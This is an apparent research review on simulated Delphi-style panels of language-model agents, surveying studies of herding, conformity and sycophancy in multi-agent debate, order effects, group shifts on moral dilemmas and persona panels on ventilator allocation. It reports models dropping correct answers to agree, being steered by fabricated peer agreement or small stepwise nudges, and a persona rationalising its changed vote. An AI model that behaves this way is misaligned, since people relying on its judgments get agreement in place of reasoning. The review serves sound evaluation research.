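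The panelists had no arguments to read, so the first shift cannot have come from another panelist's argument. The study is unusually relevant to moral panels because it asked about values. But it altered the feedback on only one goal, and its small lasting effect might have been ordinary variation. Other false-feedback experiments in the 1970s also moved panels toward a preselected answer, on questions of both fact and value, and additional rounds strengthened the effect.

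### Four ways to test a change of mind

Suppose the disability advocate raises its rating of the car ban from 2 to 3 after the first round of feedback. A researcher can investigate the change by repeating the second round many times with one thing altered.

| Change to the procedure | Result that suggests herding | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a revision without showing any peer answers | The advocate stays at 2 | Peers' reasons, not their ratings, may have caused the original move |
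| Report a false median | The advocate moves toward it | The advocate may treat the median as evidence |
| Report the median without reasons | The advocate moves just as far | The advocate may guess the missing reasons |
| Ask for a private answer after the last round | The advocate returns to 2 | "Private" has no obvious meaning for a model |

Asking a panelist to answer privately tests for what psychologists call normative influence, which *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes as conforming to avoid conflict or win acceptance. The paper contrasts this with informational influence, or conforming because others' answers may help one judge correctly. A person who conformed only to avoid conflict can return to their real opinion in private. With a language model, clearing the conversation to get a private answer also removes the arguments, so the model may return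 to its first answer even if it had learned something from them. A better test would keep the arguments in the prompt, remove the ratings, and state that no other panelist will see the reply.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe an earlier study in which they gave some human forecasters no feedback, some only averages, and some only reasons. The forecasters who received reasons were the least likely to change their answers, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy.

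Rowe and Wright took this as a sign that normative influence changes people's answers more than information does, but improves them less. That explanation works better for the group that saw averages than for the group that saw nothing. The latter had no norm to follow, yet changed its answers more than the group that read reasons. Some of the changes must have come from people reconsidering their answers on their own.

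Changing many answers is not a sign of herding. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, gave people the median and quartiles for general-knowledge questions, and in one version added a relevant fact. The fact made people change more answers and significantly improved their accuracy.

### Debate against reconsidering alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with revision alone, using teams of ten copies of a small model. In the debate condition, each agent answered a question, then revised its answer twice after reading the answers, self-reported confidence and shortened explanations of its nine peers. In the control condition, agents received a similar revision prompt containing only their own previous answer. The study used no personas, facilitator or summary.

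The table shows the results after three rounds. Agreement is the share of agents giving the team's most common answer, and accuracy is how often that answer was right. The mathematics problems used unusually large numbers, and the exam questions came from subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

| Model and questions | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, debate |
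|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, mathematics | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, exams | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

For Qwen and Llama, reading peers' responses raised agreement by 8 to 21 percentage points without making the teams more accurate, which is good evidence of herding, at least in this set-up. But most of the agreement was there without any peers. On the exam questions, Qwen's agreement was 81.7 percent when the agents worked alone and 90.1 percent with debate, so the second figure alone could make the effect of debate look much larger than it was.

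Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5 percent of agents adopted the previous round's most common answer. The comparison with the control is more informative, since an agent can give the most common answer simply because that answer is correct.

A further control, in which some agents received explanations copied from unrelated problems, helps to explain Ministral's collapse on mathematics. Compared with working alone, this irrelevant text lowered Ministral's accuracy by 17 points, to 31.3 percent, while debate lowered it by 27.6 points. Ministral seems to have been confused by long prompts more than swayed by its peers, which would also explain why its agents agreed less after debating.

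The explanations may have been too short to teach the agents much. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each one to 140 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which could easily remove the decisive step of a calculation. A debate with complete arguments might do better.

### When disagreement collapses

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied what happens when agents disagree and at least one is right. Two or three agents, running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, debated for five rounds. They read one another's explanations in full and had no facilitator. Yao and colleagues counted a case as a "disagreement collapse" if the agents did not all end up with the correct answer.

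The rate was 55 to 86 percent for pairs and 27 to 52 percent for groups of three. These figures overstate the problem because they include debates in which the agents never agreed and one was still right at the end. If two agents always ended in agreement and chose between their first answers at random, the rate would be 50 percent. Pairs did worse than that, but the rate alone doesn't show how often the correct agent gave in.

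Debating pairs were less accurate than the best single model in five of six comparisons. Groups of three beat the best single model by 2 to 7 points on one of the two tests, though a plain vote among three answers might have produced much of that gain.

To connect the failures to sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read the debates and score how far each agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself. In the debates on common-sense questions, the scores correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned correct answers. But the two measures overlap. An agent that drops a correct answer for a wrong one will usually have a poor argument for doing so, and GPT-5-mini could have scored that argument as echoing.

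### What makes a model switch

Planted answers give a cleaner test because the researcher controls what the model reads. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, had GPT-4o-mini answer multiple-choice questions alone, then told it which option one other agent had chosen, without giving reasons, and asked again. The researchers had invented the other agent and picked its answer using the probabilities the model had assigned to each option.

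The model changed its answer only 3 percent of the time when the invented peer agreed with it, 48 percent when the peer chose the model's second choice, and 29 percent even when the peer chose the option the model had considered least likely.

After seeing one unexplained answer from the peer, the model changed its opinions far more often than its answers to easy factual questions. On two sets of survey questions, it changed 61 and 69 percent of its answers when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 52 and 56 percent when the peer gave the model's last choice. On school science questions, it changed 9 percent when the peer gave its second choice and 4 percent when the peer gave its last.

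The model switched most often when it had low confidence in its own answer and high "perceived confidence" in its peer. "Perceived confidence" is a misleading term, because Cho and colleagues mostly measured it by the probability the model itself had given to the peer's answer. The result shows that a model readily adopts an answer it already finds plausible, which may be unrelated to how sure the peer sounds. Human panelists seem to behave similarly when they know little about a question. Rowe and Wright cite a study in which panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it.

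Status also had some effect. The model changed its answer 55 percent of the time when the prompt described the peer as an expert in the relevant field, and 48 percent of the time when it described the peer as an expert in another field. Delphi's anonymity would remove that cue.

In another experiment, Cho and colleagues showed the model answers from several invented peers. Some peers agreed with the model, and the rest all chose its second choice. The researchers varied how the prompt presented these answers. The table gives the correlation between the model switching its answer and the number of agreeing peers minus the number of disagreeing ones. A more negative correlation means the model followed the head count more closely.

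| What the model saw | Switched, factual | Correlation, factual | Switched, opinion | Correlation, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of peers for each answer | 22% | −0.23 | 27% | −0.47 |
| Percentage for each answer | 22% | −0.37 | 30% | −0.56 |
| Each peer's answer | 21% | −0.14 | 28% | −0.33 |
| Each peer's answer and reason | 30% | −0.07 | 30% | −0.15 |

On opinion questions, the model switched as often when shown reasons as when shown percentages, but with reasons its switching depended much less on how many peers disagreed. This supports Delphi's practice of circulating reasons, since a panelist who follows percentages does little more than join the majority. However, the model may have been open to any fluent argument rather than persuaded by the better reasons.

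The model also switched more often when the prompt listed disagreeing peers first, even though the information was the same. A facilitator should therefore vary which side it presents first.

Frequent switching doesn't always produce agreement. Cho and colleagues also ran groups of five agents that revised once after seeing one another's answers. Under conditions meant to encourage herding, agents changed 59 percent of their answers to opinion questions, and 46 percent of groups ended up unanimous. Under conditions meant to discourage it, they changed only 23 percent, yet 76 percent of groups were unanimous. When agents revise at the same time, some can leave the majority answer while others switch to it. Measuring herding therefore requires recording which answer each panelist switched to, as well as how many switched.

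### Agreement without being asked

Models can end up sounding alike even when nobody asks them to agree. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, debate 362 topics from an online forum where people invite others to challenge their views. One copy played an analyst who relied on evidence, the other played an ethicist concerned with values, and a third agent moderated neutrally. The debaters' final positions had an average similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, where 1 means identical.

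Software calculates these scores by comparing the meaning of two texts, and texts on the same subject can score as similar even if they reach opposite conclusions. One debate that Reza cites, about whether film critics judge films by their ideology, became more polarised but still had a final score of 0.770. The study also had no control in which the debaters rewrote their positions without reading each other's. So although the debaters ended up writing similar things, the study can't show that they persuaded each other.

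Panels probably sometimes converge without herding. In a debate that started from a racist claim about Detroit, the debaters moved sharply away from the claim, and nearly all of that movement happened in the first round. Most likely, both copies of the model returned to the position their training favored. A researcher can detect this kind of convergence by having each panelist revise alone.

The word "drift" may be misleading because it suggests a gradual slide, while most of the agreement in these experiments came early, with little difference between three and seven rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found that, on mathematics, Qwen adopted the most common answer nearly as often after reading two peers (69 percent) as after reading nine (73 percent).

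### Whether training causes it

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that chatbots learn it in training. People compare pairs of replies, and a separate model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that this model predicts people will like. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. On a simulated panel, the chatbot receives its peers' answers in a prompt, much as it would receive a user's opinions, so a habit of agreeing with users could carry over to peers.

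This explanation is plausible, and both Yao and colleagues and Bertalanič and Fortuna adopt it, citing earlier experiments in which models shifted toward users' views. Neither study tested whether training caused the behaviour between agents. To test that, they would have to run the same panel with one model before and after its training on human approval. Comparing Qwen, Llama and Ministral doesn't help much, because they differ in many other ways.

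There are also simpler explanations. Yao and colleagues told agents in the debate prompt to treat the other solutions "as additional advice", so an agent that gave them weight was partly following instructions. A model may also favor any answer that appears in its prompt, whether or not a peer gave it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that this accounts for most of what peer-pressure tests measure. A simple control is to include the same answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone. If the model shifts toward the answer just as much, the effect has little to do with pleasing others.

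Sycophantic drift is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about why panels converge, but the evidence that they converge is much stronger than the evidence that sycophantic drift is the reason.

### Clinging to the first answer

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping an answer they should give up. In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agents with a wrong answer corrected it only 8 to 19 percent of the time after reading their peers' answers. Some of the agents that stayed wrong clung to their first answer, but others may have switched to a different wrong answer or had peers who were also wrong. Correct agents abandoned their answers 7 to 21 percent of the time, except for Ministral agents on mathematics, which did so 70 percent of the time. The same team of models can therefore make both errors, on different questions.

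Refusing to move isn't necessarily a fault, as long as the panelist responds to good reasons to change its forecast. Rowe and Wright warn that running more rounds to force a consensus would be a mistake if panelists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts.

A researcher could test this by giving the car-ban panel a strong argument in some runs and an empty one in others, each time attributing it to the same number of panelists. The strong argument could be that the briefing omitted an exemption for disabled drivers, and the empty one that the ban "reflects modern thinking". A disability advocate who learns should move much further after reading about the exemption. One who herds would move about as far in both cases, and one who clings would not move in either.

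### Remedies

Telling models to resist their peers has surprisingly little effect. When Cho and colleagues added the instruction "Please be stubborn", agents changed 55 percent of their factual answers, the same share as without it. On opinion questions, the share rose slightly with the instruction, from 44 to 46 percent.

Yao and colleagues wrote more detailed instructions at eight levels, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first. They recommend mixing the two. Pairs of peacemakers did badly, but the evidence for a mixture is weak. With two Qwen agents on common-sense questions, the best combination scored 83.87 percent, compared with 83.62 percent without the instructions. They tried 45 combinations, so the best could easily have scored that much higher by luck. When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on the same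 questions, two troublemakers did best, scoring 82.06 percent compared with 81.00.

Contrarian personas reduce agreement. In a second experiment, Reza gave them to two copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and many debates ended with much lower similarity than before, though the change of model may account for part of this. Agreement rose again when Reza replaced the neutral moderator with one assigned to build consensus, so an organiser who wants to preserve dissent should not tell the facilitator to seek agreement.

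None of these experiments placed a single assigned dissenter on a Delphi panel. The dissenter might supply an argument that the others had missed, but its disagreement would reflect its instructions, so it should not count as a finding about the panel. The dissenter would also pull the verdict toward its own rating if it never changed that rating while everyone else changed theirs. The organiser could avoid this by circulating the dissenter's arguments but leaving its rating out of the median.

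Changing the feedback seems more promising than changing the panelists' character. The conditions that Cho and colleagues designed to discourage herding cut the share of answers that changed on opinion questions from 44 to 23 percent. However, they made three changes at once: they described peers as having only a high-school diploma, put agreeing answers first, and left out reasons. An organiser can't sensibly omit reasons, because the panel is supposed to exchange them. Withholding the median until the final round would fit Delphi better, and so would adding relevant facts, which improved accuracy in the 1970 RAND experiment. Neither has been tested much with simulated panels.

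Another option is to add a judge. When Yao and colleagues had a model choose between two Qwen agents' answers to common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 83.6 to 86.7 percent. On a moral question, adding a judge would replace the panel's verdict with one more model's opinion.

### Newer models

The experiments described so far mostly used small or older models, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested. The title refers to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. The frontier models readily moved to an answer close to their own but hardly ever to a distant one. Ten peers often had no more influence than five, and sometimes had less.

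The refusal to adopt distant answers is better than GPT-4o-mini's behaviour on survey questions, although the tasks were different. It may offer less protection on a Delphi panel. According to the study, someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, and Delphi feedback can create such steps unintentionally. A panelist who would never jump from 2 to 5 on the car ban might move to 3 when the median is 4, and then to 4 in the next round.

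*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that fabricated agreement among peers can steer a model's answers, and the effect depends on who the peers are. This is a reason to remove the names of base models, as well as the personas, from a mixed panel's feedback.

### Testing for herding without an answer key

A moral panel can't use the collapse rate in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* or the correction rates in *The Cost of Consensus*, because both measures require a correct answer.

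False feedback still works, because it tests what caused the change and not whether the change was correct. Suppose a researcher runs the car-ban panel many times, reporting a false median of 6 in half the runs and 2 in the other half, with the same written reasons in both. The strength of herding is then

$$h = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{m_{\text{high}} - m_{\text{low}}}$$

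Here *m* is the false median and *x̄* is the average revised rating of the panelists who saw it. If the averages are 4.9 and 4.1, then *h* is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2. Each extra point on the reported median moves the panel's ratings by a fifth of a point, even though the arguments are identical. An *h* of 0 would mean the reported median had no effect, and an *h* of 1 would mean the panelists followed it completely.

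In the simple model of revision, where panelists move a fixed fraction *w* of the way toward the figure they see, *h* equals *w*, so the researcher can compare *h* with the movement in an ordinary run. If panelists normally move half the way to the median but *h* is only 0.2, seeing the median accounts for less than half of their movement, and the rest must come from reading the reasons or from reconsidering on their own. A group that revises alone would help separate those two. This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which may be false if panelists find an argument more convincing when they think the majority accepts it.

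Panelists can behave reasonably and still produce a high *h*. Someone who learns that most thoughtful people disagree with them about a moral question may have a reason to reconsider, even before hearing the arguments. But that reason is weaker when the people who disagree didn't form their opinions independently. Five personas on the same base model may amount to fewer than two independent opinions, so a simulated panelist has much less reason to defer to the median than a human panelist would.

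## What discussion rounds do to moral judgments

Even without agreed correct answers, researchers can measure which way discussion moves a panel's moral judgments. They can also test whether the final judgments would differ if another panelist spoke first or if one expert were replaced.

No published study seems to have used a true Delphi procedure to measure how discussion rounds affect moral judgments. A search of preprints posted since 2025 found Delphi-style panels on other subjects, such as *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* and the forecasting panel in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. It found none in which simulated ethicists answered a moral question in anonymous rounds, though medical or philosophical journals may have published one.

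The closest evidence comes from three studies of open discussion. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models decide who was to blame in everyday conflicts. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, studied dilemmas about harming one person to help others. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, staged two debates about a shortage of ventilators.

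| Procedure | Panelists | What they read before answering again | Rounds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Several experts, anonymous to one another | A facilitator's summary | Two or more | Group statistic, with or without agreement |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Two or three different models, no personas | The other models' full verdicts and explanations | Up to four | As soon as all agree |
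| Keshmirian and colleagues | Two or three copies of one model, no personas | The whole conversation | Six | Private rating |
| Zohny | Six personas on one model | The other personas' speeches | Opening statement and rebuttal | Secret ballot |

### Who gives way in a moral debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who also ran the experiments on rewording Reddit posts, took 1,000 posts from early 2025 on the same forum, choosing those that had most divided human commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated them in pairs. In the simultaneous version, both models gave a verdict and an explanation before seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's reply and answered again. The researchers prompted the models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to agree.

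| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | Gemini 41.2%, GPT 0.6% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

(The published figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

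These percentages cover all 1,000 posts, including those on which the models agreed from the start. Among the posts on which GPT and Gemini disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict about 89 percent of the time and GPT about 1 percent. GPT was also much more lenient. It initially cleared the narrator in roughly 80 percent of posts, while Gemini did so in about half and blamed the narrator in a third. Their debates come close to the extreme case in the simple model of revision, in which only one side changes its position.

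However, Gemini did not always adopt GPT's position when it changed its verdict. It changed its verdict on 41.2 percent of posts, but the two models reached a late agreement on only 29.0 percent, so on at least 12 percent of posts Gemini changed its verdict and the two still never agreed.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested whether models that changed their verdicts also changed their reasons. They had another model label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication, and measured how much the two debaters' values overlapped. The overlap rose by 30 to 60 percent when a debate went from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6 to 17 percent when it ended in disagreement. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's emphasis on personal liberty. When GPT shifted, it most often adopted an emphasis on empathy.

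This is consistent with persuasion, but herding could also produce it, because an explanation written for a new verdict will naturally appeal to the values that support it. The labels were also rough, since a human judge's labels overlapped with the model's by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When one model speaks first

In the other version of the experiment, the models took turns, and the second read the first one's verdict before giving its own. Nearly 90 percent of debates ended in the first round when Claude went first, but only about 40 percent did when GPT went first. When the two models answered simultaneously, they agreed at once on 66 percent of posts. GPT apparently went along with Claude, while Claude disagreed with GPT more often after reading GPT's verdict than when they answered simultaneously.

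GPT therefore looks stubborn in one procedure and compliant in the other. To separate the two tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates. For a given model and post, the probability of verdict *v* is proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(\theta_v + \phi_v + \alpha\,s_v + \gamma_{\text{prev}}\,n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_{\text{within}}\,n_v^{\text{within}}\bigr)$$

Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to give that verdict, and *φ* is the post's effect on how likely that verdict is. The term *s* is 1 if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The two counts *n* are how many times the verdict came up in previous rounds and how many times it came up earlier in the current round. The table shows how much each factor multiplies the odds of a verdict.

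| Model | Gave it last round | Each time it came up in previous rounds | Each time it came up earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model would blame everyone in a particular conflict 20 percent of the time. If one earlier speaker in the round has just blamed everyone, the estimated chance that the model does the same rises to 57 percent for Gemini and about 70 percent for GPT, but stays close to 20 percent for Claude.

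On these estimates, GPT tends to keep a verdict once it has given one, but earlier speakers easily influence what that verdict is. Delphi's private first round would remove the first speaker's influence, but GPT would then tend to keep its private verdict in later rounds. An organiser who wants panelists to start from their own opinions should still use the private round, because speaking order carries no information about who is to blame.

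Speaking order also mattered with three models. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, they cleared the narrator in more than 70 percent of posts. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The models reached consensus on virtually every post, so reporting only the final agreement might look impressive but would leave out the effect of order.

When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told simultaneous debaters to value consensus as much as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often, and GPT remained the least flexible. Each experiment ran only once, so the result for any single post could easily differ on a second run. All three models are now old, and the percentages may not carry over to newer ones, but an organiser can rerun a panel in a different order with any model.

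### A shift toward accepting harm

Discussion can also shift a whole group's opinions in one direction, even when its members begin with similar views. Keshmirian and colleagues tested this with six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. The models judged whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule for a better overall outcome, the choice a utilitarian would usually favour. Some dilemmas were "personal", such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, and some were "impersonal", such as flipping a switch with the same result.

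In the solo condition, a model wrote one private argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. The prompt set group consensus as the goal, and each copy read the whole conversation before adding an argument and a rating.

Groups rated the harmful act as more acceptable in personal dilemmas, but not in impersonal ones. Keshmirian and colleagues estimated the size of the shift with a model of the form

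$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{rating} > k)}{\Pr(\text{rating} \le k)} = \beta \times \text{group} - \kappa_k + \text{dilemma effects}$$

where *group* is 1 for a group and 0 for a lone model, and *κ* sets how hard it is to exceed each rating *k*. For personal dilemmas, *β* was 0.594, so discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. If 30 percent of solo ratings were 5 or above, for example, about 44 percent of group ratings would be. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly. The multiplier ranged from about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where only groups of three showed a clear effect, to about 5.2 for Gemma 3.

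On personal dilemmas, these models' average solo ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all on the disapproving side of the neutral point of 4. A higher group rating can therefore reflect weaker disapproval rather than approval.

The paper prints one discussion in full. Two agents discussed a dilemma in which an enemy doctor will kill one of a parent's two children in an experiment and lets the parent choose which. If the parent refuses, the doctor will kill both. The agents rated the acceptability of choosing a child, and their ratings, in order, were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6.

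Each of the two agents praised the previous contribution and then gave a slightly higher rating, so their ratings rose above the range of 2 to 3 that averaging their opinions would have produced. Most of their later replies repeated points about coercion and the parent's desperation. The main new idea was that choosing a child could show "moral resilience", and neither agent questioned it. At almost every step, the interquartile range of their ratings would have shown near-perfect agreement.

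After the discussion, the agents gave private ratings of 7 and 6. The prompt for these ratings still contained the entire conversation, so they may not reflect lasting persuasion. The July 2025 version of the paper gives no separate results for the private ratings, so this example is its only evidence on whether the shift persists.

The study gives stronger evidence that the group procedure changed the ratings than that agents influenced one another. Each group member wrote six contributions under instructions to seek consensus, while a lone agent wrote one argument. Writing six drafts alone might also raise a model's ratings. The study lacks a control in which a lone agent revises six times. A similar control accounted for much of the agreement in *The Cost of Consensus*.

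In the NeurIPS conference version, Keshmirian and colleagues also discuss prompts and mixtures of agents that strengthen or weaken the shift. The size of the shift on a Delphi panel would probably depend on the prompts and the mix of agents too.

### Whether human groups do the same

Keshmirian and colleagues chose these dilemmas because human groups had already shown a similar shift. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), people judged dilemmas privately, then in a group, then privately again. The group judgments were more utilitarian than both sets of private ones. People had apparently agreed to a verdict that did not convince them, as one would expect from normative influence.

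Other human studies found different results. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, which tested people in an interdependent culture, utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9 percent when people answered intuitively to 43.7 percent after they deliberated and 37.0 percent after group discussion. In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar ran two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. Groups moved toward whatever their majority already favoured rather than becoming more utilitarian, and this time the discussion did change people's later private judgments.

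Germar's studies also suggest another reading of the results with language models. Participants judged separately whether each of the two options in a dilemma was acceptable and whether morality required it. After discussion, groups rated both options as more acceptable and less strongly required by morality, having settled on the least that everyone could agree to. A researcher who asked only whether the harmful option was acceptable would have seen its rating rise and might have called the group more utilitarian.

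Keshmirian and colleagues asked their models that question in the main experiment, so some of the shift could therefore come from the models becoming more permissive about everything. Llama 3.3 fits this explanation, since its groups also became more favourable to decisions with the worst overall outcomes. But judgments did not shift in impersonal dilemmas, which is evidence against it. A Delphi organiser could find out whether this explanation holds for a particular panel by asking for separate ratings of each option, including doing nothing.

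The comparison of why people and models shift is weaker still. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* examined whether human groups pay more attention to consequences, care less about moral norms, or are less reluctant to act. Keshmirian and colleagues summarise it as finding that only attention to consequences explained the human shift. They report that some of the six models became readier to break norms and others more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Their evidence on impartiality is hard to interpret, because the text reports an overall increase but the results for five of the six models have a negative sign in the accompanying table. It is reasonable to hypothesise that models shift for different reasons from people, but their study has not established this.

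### Two panels on ventilators

Zohny tested what happens when the membership of a moral panel changes. The system, called ADEPT, gives each persona a written profile that includes its central principle, the questions it asks, how it decides and which arguments it must avoid. OpenAI's o3 played every persona. The case was an English health system that expected 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and had only 32 machines. The panel had to choose one of four rules:

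- **Reallocation:** give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess them every 48 hours, and move a machine to someone else if a patient's score falls too far
- **Lottery for ties:** rank patients by prognosis and settle ties by a lottery that gives extra weight to people from deprived areas and health workers
- **One-time allocation:** use the first prognosis and never remove a ventilator to give it to another patient
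- **Worker bonus:** follow the reallocation rule but add points for essential workers

Each persona made an opening statement, replied to the others, and then voted in secret. The secret ballot resembled Delphi, but the debate did not, because the personas read one another's full arguments and knew which role had made each one. A neutral agent wrote a summary only after the vote. The two panels shared four members.

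| Persona | First panel's vote | Second panel's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocation | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reallocation | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | One-time allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | Not on panel |
| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | Not on panel |
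| Deontologist | Not on panel | One-time allocation |
| Legal arbiter | Not on panel | Lottery for ties |

Both panels chose the lottery for ties by four votes to two. Zohny's abstract says that all four continuing personas changed their final positions, but only three changed their votes. The disability-rights advocate voted the same way both times.

The panels had matching totals but differed more on the main dispute, which was whether doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The personas treated both the tie lottery and one-time allocation as ruling that out. On that issue, the first panel split four to two and the second was unanimous.

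Zohny suggests that the new members caused the changes. The legal arbiter argued that no English authority supports removing a ventilator solely to reallocate it, and the nurse and the consequentialist then voted against doing so. This is plausible, but each panel ran only once, and o3 ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could produce different answers. Zohny accepts that two debates are too few to show how consistent the outcomes are.

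Whether chance could explain the result depends on how stable each persona's vote is. Suppose each of the four continuing personas votes for its usual option 90 percent of the time and for one alternative otherwise. Then the chance that at least three of them change their vote between two runs of the same panel is about 2 percent. If they choose their usual option only 70 percent of the time, that chance is about 20 percent. Nobody measured this stability, but running each panel 20 or 30 times would have done so. Replacing one member at a time would also have shown whether the deontologist or the legal arbiter mattered more.

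The personas also didn't vote before the debate, so we know that the nurse voted differently on the two panels, but not whether it changed its mind during either of them. A Delphi study would have shown this, because it records a private first answer.

The consequentialist's reasons show why such changes shouldn't be taken at face value. On the first panel, it estimated that reallocation would save six to nine more people than the fixed rules. On the second, it estimated that the tie lottery would lose less than 2 percent of survivors, which is about one person even if all 58 patients live. It then offset that loss with a larger figure for public trust, legal risk and staff distress. The facts of the case had not changed. Zohny calls the revised reasoning "adaptively convenient", and it would be hard to argue that the consequentialist had learned it from the lawyer.

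### Rewarding better arguments

A natural response to poor arguments is to train models to argue better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, writing eight arguments each time. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the winners.

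The model judged arguments reasonably well. Before training, when it preferred the same argument whichever order the arguments appeared in, its choice matched human ratings about 78 percent of the time. The researchers then tested its moral judgment on separate questions.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the order of the options did | 14.3% | 6.6% |
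| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but also more willing to accept the user's premises and slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable. A larger judge confirmed that the model accepted the user's framing more often. The trained model also wrote "must" and "should" more often and offered fewer reasons and concessions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise, which is the one in the prompt.

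The changes in framing and fables are small and come from one small model without any group discussion, but they still matter to the organiser of a moral panel. Delphi feedback is part of the prompt, so a panelist that easily accepts framing might also accept the facilitator's description of the dispute. An organiser who selects base models for their steady, well-argued verdicts could be selecting for this weakness. Four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, had an even more lopsided effect, cutting order-dependent verdicts to 2.1 percent and raising accepted framing to 29.0 percent.

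### Could agreement point to the right answer?

Dalkey's defence of pooling value judgments assumed that some answers are better than others. If so, agreement among people with different principles seems to be good evidence for their shared conclusion. A conclusion that a Kantian, a lawyer and a utilitarian all reach does not depend on any one of their theories being correct. Zohny's two panels, for example, recommended the same rule for different reasons.

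The argument holds only if the panelists reached their conclusions separately. On Zohny's panels, o3 wrote every speech and cast every vote. It could have leaned toward the tie lottery from the start and then found Catholic, legal and utilitarian arguments for it. Zohny raises this possibility, noting that the base model may prefer options that seem fair or uncontroversial. An organiser could test this by asking the model the question many times without a persona. If o3 nearly always chose the tie lottery, the agreement of its personas would add very little support for it.

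Another objection is that morally irrelevant details affect the outcome of moral debates. Whether a narrator deserves blame cannot depend on whether GPT or Claude answered first. Human committees have this fault too, but a defender of simulated panels could point out that it is easier to correct in a simulation. An organiser can collect answers simultaneously, reverse the wording, change the base model and run the panel again. A verdict that stays the same across these changes deserves more confidence than the result of a single debate.

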